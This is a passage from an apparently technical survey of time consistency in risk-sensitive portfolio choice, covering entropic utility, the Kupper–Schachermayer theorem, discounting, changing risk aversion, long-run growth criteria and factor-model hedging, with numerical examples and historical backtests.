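which, apart from a constant, is −4 times the expected squared distance of X from 0.375. This is an expected utility, so it obeys Bellman's principle. After tails, an investor with this target is 0.375 short of it if she stays, a squared distance of 0.141. The gamble brings the expected squared distance down to 0.116, so she is glad to take it. Czichowsky shows how to find the precommitted portfolio in general by first solving a problem of this quadratic kind.

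In these terms, the investor who reconsiders after tails lowers her target. The target for γ = −8 is always the mean of her plan plus 1/8. Once she decides to stay at 0, the target is 0.125, which makes the gamble unattractive. Whether she ought to keep the old target depends on why she had it. A fund manager whose client will judge the result by its mean and variance over a period fixed in advance has good reason to keep it, but a private investor who has just lost the toss may have none. The target is also flawed because results above it count against the plan, including the 0.4 that heads pays.

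Vigna (2020), in *On time consistency for mean-variance portfolio selection*, compares three investors who trade one stock continuously and apply the mean-variance objective to final wealth. The precommitted investor has the highest score at the starting date because her plan is chosen to maximise it. The consistent planner comes second, and the investor who re-optimises at every moment comes last. For the stock used earlier, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.25, and a ten-year horizon, Vigna's formulas imply that the planner gets 72 per cent of the precommitted investor's gain in score over the deposit, and the re-optimising investor 57 per cent. Over horizons longer than about 17.6 years, the re-optimising investor scores less than she would by leaving everything on deposit.

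That ranking compares the investors only as of the starting date. Vigna also calculates, as of the start, each investor's expected score at each later date. By this measure the consistent planner does better than the re-optimising investor up to a certain date and worse afterwards. In their survey *Who Are I*, He and Zhou (2021) doubt that either type of behaviour can meaningfully be called superior, because there is no common standard for comparing them. They cite a model by Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin in which people who overvalue the present decide when to collect an immediate reward. Those who foresee their own impatience collect it too early and do worse in the long run than the naive ones, who don't foresee it.

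Vigna (2021) reaches a similar conclusion by separating two properties that are often conflated under the name "time consistency": the rest of the plan is always optimal, and the investor always acts on her current preferences. In a linear problem she can have both. In a mean-variance problem, the precommitted investor has them only at the starting date. The re-optimising investor always acts on her current preferences, but her actions over any longer period are not optimal under the objective of any date. The consistent planner has neither property with respect to her original objective, but has both with respect to a different, linear one.

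Precommitment also has the practical drawback that people can't change their plans later. Strotz thought people don't use it more because they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, and so value that flexibility. The coin example leaves out this drawback because the investor knows every possible outcome in advance. A real investor who binds herself to take more risk after a loss may learn something about the market from that loss, but she can't adjust her plan in response.

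### The Kupper–Schachermayer theorem

One might hope to find another objective that avoids the reversal and still measures risk in some way other than an exponential average. Kupper and Schachermayer proved that there is very little room for one. Let U_t(X) be the score that an investor gives at date t to a bounded random result X, using everything she knows by then. Their theorem, restated for scores instead of risks, assumes the following:

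- Normalisation: a result of zero scores zero.
- Cash-additivity: adding an amount that she already knows at date t raises U_t by that amount.
- Monotonicity: a result that is never lower than another does not score less.
- Law-invariance: the score at the start depends only on the probability distribution of X.
- Time consistency: U₀(X) = U₀(U_t(X)) for every later date t.
- Relevance: a chance of losing some fixed amount, with nothing to set against it, scores below zero.

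The setting must also be rich enough that new, continuous randomness arrives in every period. Under these conditions there is a single γ such that U_t is the entropic utility μ^γ, calculated with the information available at date t. Conversely, every such entropic utility meets the conditions. Setting γ = 0 gives the plain expectation, and the limit γ = −∞, which gives a plan's worst possible outcome, is also allowed. Relevance excludes the opposite limit, the best possible outcome, because an investor who looked only at that would ignore any loss that wasn't certain. Positive values of γ are allowed unless we also require that diversification never increases risk.

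The proof builds gambles out of tiny coin tosses. Each toss wins or loses a small amount ε and comes with a sure supplement that makes the investor indifferent to the package. Some entropic investor is indifferent to the same package. Time consistency and cash-additivity imply that our investor is also indifferent to a long run of these packages, even if she stops when her total reaches one of two chosen levels. Stopping this way produces a gamble between the two levels, whose score must equal the amount she started with. The entropic investor gives it the same score. By law-invariance, any other gamble with the same distribution also has this score. Repeating the construction along a tree approximates every bounded gamble, with an error that vanishes as ε shrinks to zero, so the investor's attitude to very small tosses determines how she scores every bounded gamble.

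*Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre, 2026) proves that two periods are enough for the conclusion, whereas the original proof used an infinite horizon. The restriction therefore applies even to short plans.

Mean-variance on log-wealth fails monotonicity and time consistency. Expected shortfall is monotone but, as the example of the worst-half investor showed, not time-consistent. Averaging the scores of two entropic investors also breaks time consistency, even though each investor is consistent alone. In the coin example, a committee might average the scores of a Kelly investor and an investor with γ = −20. The plan to gamble then scores 0.008 less than the plan to stay, so the committee decides in advance against gambling. After tails, the gamble scores 0.017 and the committee takes it, so this time the reversal is towards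 the gamble.

Pitera and Stettner attribute the frequent use of the entropic utility in control problems to its uniqueness. This gives an investor less reason to use it if she doesn't accept the conditions that make it unique, and two of them are open to dispute.

A second theorem by Kupper and Schachermayer drops cash-additivity. Assuming continuity and a slightly stricter form of monotonicity, it shows that the time-consistent, law-invariant criteria are exactly the certainty equivalents of expected utility, u⁻¹(E[u(X)]), where u is any continuous, increasing function. Adding cash-additivity restricts u to the exponential. When X is log-wealth, cash-additivity makes the investor's attitude to proportional risks independent of how rich she is. An investor whose caution about such risks changes with her wealth has no reason to accept this condition, and she can still be time-consistent. The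 condition also depends on the choice of scale. If X were wealth in money instead of its logarithm, an investor with a cash-additive criterion would risk the same sum whether she was rich or poor.

Law-invariance is the other condition in dispute. Beiglböck and colleagues point out that it ignores when the investor learns the outcome. Their weaker replacement requires two plans to have the same score only if their outcomes have the same probabilities and the information about those outcomes arrives in the same way. Many more objectives then qualify, because the investor can choose almost any law-invariant measure for a single period and apply it backwards, one period at a time.

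The worst-half investor can become consistent in this way. After tails she scores the gamble at −0.1. Before the toss she takes the worst half of 0.4 and −0.1, which is −0.1. Staying scores 0, so she rejects the gamble at both dates. If a single draw decided between the same three final results, with the same probabilities, she would score it at 0.1. Learning the outcome in two steps instead of one therefore lowers her score by 0.2 in log-wealth, equivalent to losing 18 per cent of her money. That may be reasonable for someone who has to make spending decisions between the steps, but it is hard to justify for an investor who cares only about her final wealth. Her score would also depend on how many periods she divides the year into.

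## Discounting, changing risk aversion and infinite horizons

The entropic investor kept to her plan after tails because she applied the same γ to the same total log return at both dates. If she discounts later returns or grows more cautious, she can reverse a decision as the mean-variance investor did. If she considers only growth over an infinite horizon, too many plans count as best.

### Discounted log returns

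Control problems without a final date often weight the reward of period t by β^t, with β a little below one, to keep the total finite. Applied to the log returns X₀, X₁, X₂, …, this gives the objective

μ^γ(X₀ + βX₁ + β²X₂ + …).

If the periods are independent, the score is a sum with one term for each period, and the term for period t is

μ^γ(β^t X_t) = (1/γ) ln E[exp(γβ^t X_t)] = β^t × (entropic utility of X_t with parameter γβ^t).

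The factor β^t in front doesn't affect which action is best in that period, but the changed parameter does. The investor judges the log return of period t as if her γ were γβ^t, which shrinks towards zero. In a market with constant drift and volatility, her best holding is therefore 1/(1 − γβ^t) times the Kelly position. With γ = −4 and β = 0.95 she plans as follows:

| Period | Effective γ | Share of Kelly |
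|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 20% |
| 20 | −1.43 | 41% |
| 50 | −0.31 | 76% |
| 100 | −0.02 | 98% |

When period 20 arrives, she may restart the discounting as if it were period 0. Her effective γ is then −4 again, and she holds 20 per cent instead of the planned 41. If she restarts in every period, she holds 20 per cent for ever. Measured by her original objective, this earns only 70 per cent of her original plan's gain over the bank deposit. A Kelly investor avoids the conflict because her γ is zero and remains zero when multiplied by β^t.

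If she keeps discounting from her original start date, the rest of her plan is still best in period 20, so she is consistent. But her holding depends on how long ago she started, so two investors with the same γ and β who started twenty years apart hold different portfolios. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz point out that such a plan is inconsistent only if the rule can depend only on the market's current state. It becomes consistent once the investor includes the current weight β^t in the state. Nested evaluation, with a discount at each step, would also remove the conflict and keep her at 20 per cent throughout.

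An investor who reinvests everything seems to have little reason to discount log returns, because a gain of 5 per cent raises her final wealth by the same proportion in period 20 as in period 0. One possible reason is that she might have to stop early. If she stops with probability 1 − β after each period, the discounted sum of expected log returns equals her expected final log-wealth, which is the Kelly objective. For other values of γ, the discounted objective differs from the expected power utility of wealth at the random stopping date. Maximising that utility calls for the same holding in every period, 20 per cent at γ = −4, so an uncertain horizon does not justify a drift towards Kelly.

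### When a discounted plan settles down

*Policy Stability and Ultimate Stationarity in Discounted Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Control* (Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner, 2026) studies systems with finitely many states and actions. It proves that for every β below one there is a range of γ around zero in which a single stationary policy, which uses the same rule at every date, is optimal. Since γβ^t shrinks towards zero, it enters this range after finitely many periods, so every such problem has an optimal plan that eventually becomes stationary. The result goes back to Stratton Jaquette's work in the 1970s. Bäuerle and colleagues wrote a new proof because they could not reconstruct parts of the original and found that one of its inequalities was false as stated.

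The plan settles on a rule that is optimal for a risk-neutral investor with the same discount factor. If several rules tie on the expected discounted total, a risk-averse investor ends up with the rule that has the lowest second moment, then, among any still tied, the one with the highest third moment, and so on.

Their example is a series of lotteries, one every second period, each with a prize of 7. Before each lottery the player chooses between paying 1 for an 80 per cent chance of winning, paying nothing for a 50 per cent chance, and receiving 1 but having only a 20 per cent chance. With γ = −1 and β = 0.95, the options add these amounts to her score:

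| Option | First lottery | Fourth | Fifth | Total if always chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay 1, win with 80% | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 21.4 |
| Free, win with 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 15.5 |
| Receive 1, win with 20% | 1.22 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 15.6 |

The best plan is to take the sure payment four times and then pay for the better odds forever, which scores 22.8. No stationary policy scores as high. A player who treated every lottery as the first would take the sure payment every time and score 15.6.

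That player would be right if she did not discount. For the long-run average with γ = −1, taking the sure payment every time is optimal, and paying for better odds is best only when γ lies between −0.67 and 0.43. The rule that a discounted plan settles on can therefore be a poor guide to the undiscounted problem, because discounting has removed most of the risk aversion by then. The plan's first decision rule is a better guide. Bäuerle and colleagues cite a theorem from their earlier work showing that, if the system mixes well enough, this rule is optimal for the long-run average once β is close enough to one. In the stock example, the investor's first holding, 20 per cent of Kelly, is likewise the undiscounted entropic answer for γ = −4, and her later holdings approach the answer for γ = 0.

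The settling result requires a finite system. It can fail with infinitely many states, and the stock investor, who can choose any fraction, approaches the Kelly position without ever reaching it. If she could hold only multiples of 10 per cent of the Kelly position, she would hold the full position from period 85 onwards. The time a plan takes to settle does not always move in one direction as β rises. It does when the lottery prize is 7, but not when the prize is 3.5, where the risk-neutral player's own choice changes at a β of about 0.9525.

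### Risk aversion that changes

Investors' risk aversion also seems to change over time. *Equilibrium Investment with Random Risk Aversion* (2025) cites several empirical studies in which it varies with market conditions and often rises in crises and falling markets. In the two-step example, suppose the investor has γ = −4 before the toss but γ = −8 after tails.

| | Stay | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
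| Before the toss, γ = −4 | 0.127 | 0.150 |
| After tails, γ = −8 | 0 | −0.018 |

She plans to gamble and then refuses, although both her selves use entropic utility. To see where the earlier proof breaks down, write γ₀ for the parameter before the toss and γ₁ for the one after it. Replacing each branch with its later score now gives

(1/γ₀) ln E[(E[exp(γ₁X) | toss])^(γ₀/γ₁)].

If γ₀ = γ₁, the outer exponent is one and the expression reduces to μ^γ(X). If they differ, the two evaluations generally disagree. *Dynamic risk measures* (2010) uses this calculation to show that a constant γ makes entropic scores time-consistent. It also shows that time consistency requires a constant γ if γ can depend only on the date, or if enough new information keeps arriving.

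The same paper proves that preferences stay partly consistent over time if γ only rises or only falls. An investor who grows more cautious may later refuse a gamble that she planned to take. But if she will prefer the gamble to some sure amount whatever she learns, she already prefers it today. If she grows less cautious instead, the same holds when she will prefer the sure amount. *A Multi Period Equilibrium Pricing Model* (2012) likewise attributes its traders' inconsistency to changing risk aversion. In a two-period case it finds that the consistent strategy does better, but it measures this by the trader's later risk aversion, and her earlier risk aversion would favour the original plan.

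A γ that depends on the remaining horizon causes the same trouble. Suppose a bettor on the 0.6 coin sets γ = −1/n when n tosses remain, perhaps because she feels she can take more risk in a longer game. With a hundred tosses to go, she plans to stake 0.198 of her wealth on every toss, including the last, but when only the last toss remains, she wants to stake 0.101.

Letting γ depend on wealth needs more care because it can lead an investor to abandon her own plan. Suppose she uses γ = −1 while her wealth is at least 100 and γ = −3 when it is lower. At 100 she plans to hold half the Kelly position in the stock, whatever happens later. If a loss then takes her below 100, she cuts her holding to a quarter of the Kelly position. Evaluated with γ = −1, this cut lowers her yearly score in excess of interest from 1.563 to 1.172 per cent.

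Another investor can cut her holding after a loss without being inconsistent. Suppose the interest rate is zero and her utility is (W − 50)^γ/γ with γ = −1, so that she will not risk falling below 50. Her relative risk aversion is 2W/(W − 50), which is 4 at a wealth of 100 and 6 at 75, so she holds a quarter of the Kelly position at 100 and a sixth at 75. She planned this from the start and, unlike the investor who switches from γ = −1 to γ = −3, judges final wealth by the same utility function throughout.

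The investor may also be unsure of her γ. *Equilibrium Investment with Random Risk Aversion* builds on a proposal by Desmettre and Steffensen (2023) to average her certainty equivalents over the possible values. Suppose γ is −1 or −7 with equal probability. For the stock with a Sharpe ratio of 0.25, the best constant holding is about 24 per cent of Kelly with fifty years to go, but 20 per cent just before the end. The certainty equivalent with γ = −1 grows faster and so dominates the average over long horizons. As the horizon shortens, the investor wants to hold less than she planned.

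One response is to look for an equilibrium strategy, from which no later self gains by deviating briefly. *An Integral Equation in Portfolio Selection with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2024) applies this approach to random risk aversion and to a mean-variance objective whose risk aversion depends on the investor's situation. In *Equilibrium investment under dynamic preference uncertainty* (2025), relative risk aversion follows a geometric Brownian motion. The equilibrium holding contains an extra hedging term because the investor adjusts her position today in anticipation of changes in her risk aversion.

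### What the long-run average ignores

Without discounting and with a constant γ, the usual objective is the limit of (1/T) μ^γ(ln W_T), which does not depend on what happens in any fixed number of early periods. For the stock and γ = −1, half Kelly from today has the same long-run score, 1.563 per cent a year above interest, as a plan that keeps everything on deposit for a thousand years and then switches to half Kelly. But at every date after the switch, the delay has lowered the certainty equivalent by as much as dividing wealth by about six million would.

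This indifference also permits endless postponement. The plan "stay on deposit this year and start next year" has the best possible long-run score, so an investor who checks only that score has no reason to reject it. She can adopt the same plan again every year and earn only the deposit interest.

A bad period of unlimited length is a different matter. Suppose a slump gives a log return of −0.05 a year and has a 10 per cent chance of ending each year, after which the return is 0.05 for ever. The slump will almost surely end, so the Kelly score is 0.05. At γ = −2, however, the long-run score during the slump is

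−0.05 + ln(0.9)/(−2) = 0.0027.

The probability that the slump has lasted throughout falls by 10 per cent a year, but the factor exp(γX) for that history grows by 10.5 per cent a year, which almost offsets the fall.

### How the Bellman equation chooses among tied plans

Let x be the current state of the market, X the log return of the coming period and x′ the next state. The Bellman equation for the long-run objective is

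λ + v(x) = max over actions of μ^γ(X + v(x′)).

The number λ is the best long-run score per period, and v(x) measures, in log-wealth, how good a starting point x is. Applying the equation n times gives, for any plan,

μ^γ(total log return over n periods + v(final state)) ≤ nλ + v(x).

A plan that takes the maximising action in every period reaches this bound, so it is best over every finite horizon if the investor adds v(final state) to her final log-wealth. With that term added, her objective is still an ordinary entropic one with a constant γ and no discounting, so she has no reason to abandon the plan later. If v is bounded, its effect on the score per period vanishes as n grows, so the plan is also best for the long-run average.

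The stock has only one state, so v drops out and the equation determines only the best holding over the next year. At γ = −1 this holding is half Kelly, and each year of delay loses 0.01563 in log-wealth. The equation therefore rules out the thousand-year delay that the limit allows.

Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz report that, apart from special cases, a solution exists only if the system mixes well and γ is close enough to zero. A single λ is also not always enough. In the slump example, the best score depends on whether the slump is over. Pitera and Stettner use discounting to find a solution when trading has costs. They first solve the problem with a γ that shrinks every period, then let the discount approach zero.

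### A definition of consistency for limits

Bielecki and colleagues propose a different notion of consistency for long-run criteria. For negative γ, it requires that a plan's score today be no higher than the expected value of its score at any later date, which may depend on what the investor learns by then. For positive γ, the inequality is reversed. They prove that the long-run entropic criterion satisfies these conditions.

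The slump fits this definition. Its score today is 0.0027. After ten years, there is a 65 per cent chance that the slump is over and the score is 0.05, so the expected score is then about 0.0335. News improves a cautious investor's score on average because it can rule out the worst histories.

In an example by Bielecki and colleagues, the long-run growth rate is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and each period the investor learns which half of the remaining interval contains it. For every negative γ, whether −0.01 or −100, the score is the lowest growth rate still possible, which starts at 0 and is either 0 or 0.5 after the first period. For every positive γ, the score is the highest rate still possible, and for Kelly it is the midpoint. Uncertainty about a permanent growth rate does not average out over time, while the investor's aversion to it rises with the horizon, so in the limit even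 a slightly cautious investor considers only the lowest possible rate.

The definition constrains how one plan's score changes over time, but it does not ensure that the investor will keep following a plan that is best today. Suppose a coin toss puts her either in a market where she can earn at most 1 per cent a year for certain, or in one where she can earn 5 per cent. For negative γ, her long-run score before the toss is the lower of the two rates. A plan that earns only 1 per cent in the better market is therefore among the best today, but she will reject it once she is in that market. She can avoid this by requiring her plan to be best in each market separately, which does not lower her score before the toss.

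## A market whose expected returns change over time

So far the stock's expected excess return has been the same every year. An investor who believes that interest rates, dividend yields or unemployment figures help to forecast returns will want to adjust her holding as they change. Merton added such factors to his model in 1973, but the extended model is hard to solve for a fixed horizon. In *Risk sensitive asset allocation*, Bielecki and colleagues noted that three factors were close to the most that numerical methods could handle. The long-run entropic objective makes the problem much easier, and Bielecki and Pliska used it in their 1999 model. There, each asset's expected return is a constant plus a linear combination of observable factors, and the factors follow linear equations with normal noise.

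### The best holding with one factor

Take one stock, one factor x and a deposit that pays interest at rate r. Over a short interval dt,

dS/S = (r + e) dt + σ dB,

dx = m dt + ν dZ.

The interest rate r, the excess return e and the factor's drift m may all depend on x. ν is the factor's volatility, and ρ is the correlation between the noises dB and dZ.

The Bellman equation of the last section tells the investor to maximise the entropic utility of the coming log return plus the value, in log-wealth, of the state she will reach, here written φ(x). If she holds a fraction f of her wealth in the stock, the two quantities change by

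d ln W = (r + fe − f²σ²/2) dt + fσ dB,

dφ = (mφ′ + ν²φ″/2) dt + νφ′ dZ.

Their sum is normal over a short interval, so its entropic utility is the mean plus γ/2 times the variance. The variance per year is f²σ² + 2fρσνφ′ + ν²φ′², where the middle term comes from the correlation. With λ for the best long-run score per year, the equation becomes

λ = max over f of { r + fe − f²σ²/2 + mφ′ + ν²φ″/2 + (γ/2)(f²σ² + 2fρσνφ′ + ν²φ′²) }.

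The derivative with respect to f is zero where e − (1 − γ)fσ² + γρσνφ′ = 0, and so

f = e/((1 − γ)σ²) + γρνφ′/((1 − γ)σ).

The first part is the fractional Kelly holding, which now moves with e, and the second is the hedging term. Suppose that γ is negative and φ′ is positive, so that a higher x means better prospects. If ρ is negative, the stock tends to gain when x falls and prospects worsen, so the investor holds more of it than the fractional Kelly amount. If ρ is positive, the stock tends to gain when prospects improve, so she holds less than that amount.

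A Kelly investor has no hedging term because her γ is zero. She considers only the sum of expected log returns, so it doesn't matter to her whether a loss today coincides with worse prospects for tomorrow. The term also vanishes when ρ = 0, since the stock then can't hedge changes in the factor. Otherwise, a risk-averse investor is generally not a fractional Kelly bettor, because no fixed share of the Kelly position matches her holding at every level of x.

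### Finding φ and the growth rate

Putting the best f back into the equation gives

λ = r + mφ′ + ν²φ″/2 + (γ/2)ν²φ′² + (e + γρσνφ′)²/(2(1 − γ)σ²).

The unknowns are the number λ and the function φ. When r, e and m are linear in x, a quadratic φ solves the equation, and we find its coefficients by matching the x², x and constant terms. The x² terms usually give two candidate solutions. The exponential average replaces the true probabilities with reweighted ones, and we use the only candidate that keeps the factor from diverging under the reweighted probabilities.

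Bielecki and Pliska assumed that the noise in the factors is independent of the noise in asset prices (ρ = 0). The investor then doesn't need φ to choose her holding. At each moment she maximises fe − (1 − γ)f²σ²/2, the expected excess return minus a penalty for volatility. With many assets this is a quadratic program, which is routine to solve even with limits on each holding, so Bielecki and colleagues consider models with dozens or hundreds of factors manageable. The same rule is also optimal over every finite horizon. The investor still needs the equation to find λ. This rate does not depend on the initial state of the factors, and it approaches Kelly's growth rate as γ approaches zero.

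### A stock that responds to interest rates

The only factor in the example that Bielecki and colleagues solve is the short-term interest rate. It follows the Vasicek model, in which the rate drifts back towards a fixed average while normally distributed noise disturbs it. They set the average at 5 per cent, the speed of return at 1 per year and the rate's volatility at 2 percentage points. The stock's volatility is 20 per cent, and its expected return is 10 per cent when the rate is at its average.

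How the interest rate affects the stock holding depends on how the stock's expected return responds to the rate. If the expected return rises point for point with the rate, the excess return stays at 5 per cent and the holding never changes. If the expected return falls by one point when the rate rises by one, the excess return falls by two points. A Kelly investor then puts 225 per cent of her wealth in the stock at a rate of 3 per cent, 125 per cent at a rate of 5 per cent and 25 per cent at a rate of 7 per cent. An investor with γ = −1 holds half as much in the stock at each rate.

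Their formulas give these yearly figures, which include interest:

| Response to a one-point rise in the rate | Growth, Kelly | Growth, γ = −1 | Score, γ = −1 | Growth, γ = −3 | Score, γ = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up one point | 8.13% | 7.34% | 6.54% | 6.37% | 5.72% |
| None | 8.38% | 7.53% | 6.68% | 6.48% | 5.82% |
| Down one point | 9.13% | 8.09% | 7.06% | 6.80% | 6.02% |

The investor at γ = −1 gives up a quarter of Kelly's excess growth by being more cautious, the same share as in the constant market. All three investors gain when the stock's expected excess return fluctuates, because they hold more stock when it is higher. Kelly's excess growth is half the average squared Sharpe ratio, which rises as the ratio varies more around a given mean. Risk rises too. At γ = −1, the gap between growth and score widens from 0.80 percentage points in the first row to 1.03 in the last. Bielecki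 and colleagues found that a more volatile interest rate has much the same effect as a stronger response.

Hedging matters mainly for factors that persist for years, as a small change to the example shows. Suppose the excess return stays at 5 per cent, but the stock tends to rise when the interest rate falls, with ρ = −0.5. The rate soon returns to its average, so one extra percentage point of interest today is worth one per cent of wealth in total, and φ′ = 1. At γ = −1, the hedging term then adds only 2.5 per cent of wealth to the holding of 62.5 per cent. If the rate returned to its average ten times more slowly, φ′ would be 10 and the term would add 25 per cent of wealth.

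Bielecki and colleagues conjectured a hedging term of this form for correlated noise. They gave bonds as a case that needs it, since bond prices move with the interest rates that serve as factors. Bielecki and Pliska later developed a version of Merton's 1973 model with the long-run objective and applied it to bonds in *Risk-sensitive ICAPM with application to fixed-income management* (2004).

### How the rule did on past data

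Bielecki and colleagues tested the approach on American data from January 1983 to November 1997, re-estimating the parameters every month. With γ = −1 and three factors (two interest rates and the dividend yield), the average return was 25.6 per cent a year at a volatility of 18.5 per cent. Keeping a constant 130 per cent of wealth in stocks returned 21.6 per cent a year at nearly the same volatility. This is a good result for factors that explained less than 4 per cent of the variation in the next month's returns.

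The result is also fragile. The strategies with one factor or none did worse than constant holdings at every level of volatility. The three-factor strategy turned over about five times the portfolio's value each year, and the test ignored trading costs. The test also violated the assumption of independent noise, because a fall in share prices raises the dividend yield. The authors knew this but ran the test anyway, so the strategy they tested lacks a hedging term that its own model requires.

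Their Australian test, from 1985 to 1997, allowed short positions of up to 100 per cent of wealth. The three-factor strategy turned 1,000 dollars into 11,267 at γ = 0, 19,384 at γ = −1 and 21,693 at γ = −3. A Kelly investor (γ = 0) who knew the true parameters would have the highest expected growth, so the reversed order suggests that estimation errors or bad luck greatly reduced her final wealth.

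Bielecki and Pliska offer a theoretical argument for γ = −1, using a version of the example with a constant interest rate. They compare the chance that the realised growth rate exceeds Kelly's expected rate with the chance that it falls below the interest rate. Over long horizons, the ratio of the first chance to the second rises fastest at half Kelly. For a stock with a Sharpe ratio of 0.25, it rises by about 1.6 per cent a year at half Kelly and 0.8 per cent at full Kelly. The argument is weak, because at half Kelly both chances shrink towards zero and other thresholds would favour a different γ.

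### A price that reverts to its trend

Hedging has its most striking effect when the stock's own price is the factor. Fleming and Sheu (1999), in *Optimal Long Term Growth Rate of Expected Utility of Wealth*, study a stock whose log-price fluctuates around a straight-line trend. Let y be the gap between the log-price and the trend, shifted by a constant so that it averages zero. It follows

dy = −cy dt + σ dB,

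and the stock's excess return is e = b − cy, where b is the average excess return. A price above trend promises lower returns. The same noise drives the price and the factor, so ρ = 1 and ν = σ.

Their solution is

f = b/σ² − cy/(σ²√(1 − γ)),

λ = r + b²/(2σ²) + c/(2(1 + √(1 − γ))).

With b = 5 per cent, σ = 20 per cent and c = 0.1, so that the price closes about a tenth of the gap each year, the formulas give:

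| γ | Holding at an excess return of 5% | Holding at 6% | Score above interest | Score if the excess return were always 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 125% | 150% | 5.63% | 3.13% |
| −1 | 125% | 143% | 5.20% | 1.56% |
| −2 | 125% | 139% | 4.96% | 1.04% |
| Limit of −∞ | 125% | 125% | 3.13% | 0 |

At the average excess return, even the most cautious investor holds the full Kelly position. For γ = −1 the fractional Kelly part is 62.5 per cent and the hedging term supplies the other 62.5. To see why, substitute the equation for y into the change in log-wealth at a constant f:

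d ln W = (r + fb − f²σ²/2) dt + f dy.

The first part is certain. The second adds up to f times the change in y, and the spread of y stops growing after some years. Over a long horizon, a constant holding therefore has almost no risk per year, and every investor limited to constant holdings chooses the f that maximises the certain part. Caution only reduces how strongly an investor bets on the price returning to trend.

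This conclusion depends on the price always returning to a known trend. If the trend itself changed unpredictably, those changes would add risk that accumulates over time, and cautious investors would again hold less than Kelly.

### Where the long-run value is finite

The formula gives a finite λ for every γ below 1. As γ approaches 1, the score above interest approaches 8.1 per cent in the example, while in Merton's market with constant returns it rises without limit.

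A finite value doesn't guarantee that the formula for f attains it. Fleming and Sheu prove that it does when γ lies between −3 and 0, or between 0 and 1. At γ = −3 and below, the formula fails. It bets more as the price moves further from its trend, and if the horizon ends before the price returns, these bets show a loss proportional to the square of the gap. For γ below −3, the average of W^γ becomes infinite at some finite horizon, and the score becomes minus infinity. In the example with γ = −8, this happens after about six years.

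Capping the holding removes the problem. With a high enough cap, the long-run score comes as close to λ as the investor likes, but she must fix the cap before letting the horizon grow. The same threshold of −3 applies when she is not allowed to sell short.

Even where the long-run rule is optimal, it can be a poor choice for a finite horizon. With γ = −1 and an excess return at its average of 5 per cent, the best holding is 123 per cent with fifty years to go, 107 per cent with twenty, 90 per cent with ten and 62.5 per cent just before the end. The holding falls because hedging becomes less useful as the investor has fewer years left to take advantage of better returns. She plans this decline from the start and, since her γ is constant, has no reason to abandon the plan.

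*Portfolios and risk premia for the long run* (2012) measures the loss from ignoring the end date as the rise in the safe rate that would compensate for it. An investor with γ = −1 who starts at the average excess return and follows the long-run rule loses 1.3 percentage points a year over ten years, 0.9 over twenty and 0.4 over fifty. The paper also shows that, with a long enough horizon, an investor prefers the long-run portfolio to the best finite-horizon one if its fees are even slightly lower, though in this example that horizon is longer than most careers.

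The model also changes what a target growth rate implies. *Long time asymptotics for optimal investment* gives explicit solutions for linear factor models when the investor wants to avoid falling short of a target. In this section's model, a target of 4.89 per cent above interest corresponds to γ = −1. For any target below 3.125 per cent, a constant holding of 125 per cent makes the chance of a shortfall shrink faster than any exponential, so no finite γ corresponds to the target. With that holding and a target of 2 per cent, the chance of a shortfall is about 2 per cent after 100 years and 0.003 per cent after 200.

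### Solving the problem by changing the probabilities

The hedging problem is awkward for standard control theory because the investor's holding has no influence on the factor, yet the noise in her portfolio is inside an exponential, where it doesn't average out. In 2002, Kuroda and Nagai addressed this by reweighting the possible histories according to the portfolio's noise. Under the new probabilities, the factor's drift is m + γρσνf instead of m, so the holding affects the factor, as in an ordinary control problem. For negative γ, the reweighting gives more weight to histories in which the portfolio does badly, along with the factor movements that tend to accompany them.

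Lleo and Runggaldier reach the same solution in one step, through the worst-case formula for entropic utility, which they call free energy–entropy duality. The investor plays a game against an imaginary opponent who alters the drifts of the stock and the factor at a cost in relative entropy. Lleo and Runggaldier prove that it makes no difference which player moves first, and that the investor's best response is the Kelly holding for the altered market:

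f = (e + γσ²f + γρσνφ′)/σ².

The term γσ²f is the reduction in expected return that also appeared for the stock with constant drift. The last term is new and can offset this reduction. For the trend-reverting stock at γ = −1 and an excess return of 5 per cent, the two terms are −5 and +5 percentage points. A lower return now would leave the price further below its trend and raise later returns, so the opponent gains nothing by reducing the current return.

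They illustrate their benchmark-relative strategy, now with its hedging term, using thirteen American exchange-traded funds, six factors, a five-year horizon and γ = −1. The benchmark is 90 per cent large and 10 per cent medium-sized companies. They estimated the parameters from daily data for June 2018 to December 2024 and simulated 5,000 histories:

| Daily log return above interest | Benchmark | Risk-sensitive, γ = −1 | Kelly |
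|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.051% | 0.244% | 0.308% |
| Standard deviation | 1.17% | 4.32% | 7.82% |
| Mean divided by standard deviation | 0.043 | 0.057 | 0.039 |

The risk-sensitive investor keeps 79 per cent of Kelly's mean with 55 per cent of its standard deviation. The return levels are too high to be believable forecasts, since a daily mean of 0.244 per cent would multiply wealth by about 1.85 every year. The simulation treats estimates from six and a half years of data as true, and both portfolios use heavy leverage to exploit them. Lleo and Runggaldier present the exercise as an illustration of the method.

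### Experimenting with the holding

An investor who distrusts such estimates might instead use reinforcement learning, which improves a decision rule by trying out actions and observing the results. Lleo and Runggaldier (2026) prepare the model for this in *Exploratory Randomization for Discrete-Time Risk-Sensitive Benchmarked Investment Management with Reinforcement Learning*. Their investor rebalances at fixed dates and each time adds a random, normally distributed amount to her intended holding. The best holding still combines Kelly, benchmark and hedging portfolios, but their weights now change over time.

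With one stock of volatility σ, random variation in the holding with standard deviation ψ reduces the growth rate by ψ²σ²/2. If volatility is 20 per cent and this variation has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the growth rate falls by 0.08 percentage points a year. The opponent in the game may also bias the random variation, but the bias is zero at the solution.

The solution requires ψ² to be below 1/(|γ|σ²Δt), where Δt is the time between rebalancing dates. Lleo and Runggaldier take this to mean that investors should explore less if they are more risk-averse, hold more volatile assets or rebalance less often, while a Kelly investor faces no such limit. It is plausible that each of these factors should reduce exploration, but the limit is extremely loose. At γ = −1, with a volatility of 20 per cent and monthly rebalancing, it allows a standard deviation ψ of about 1,700 per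 cent of wealth.

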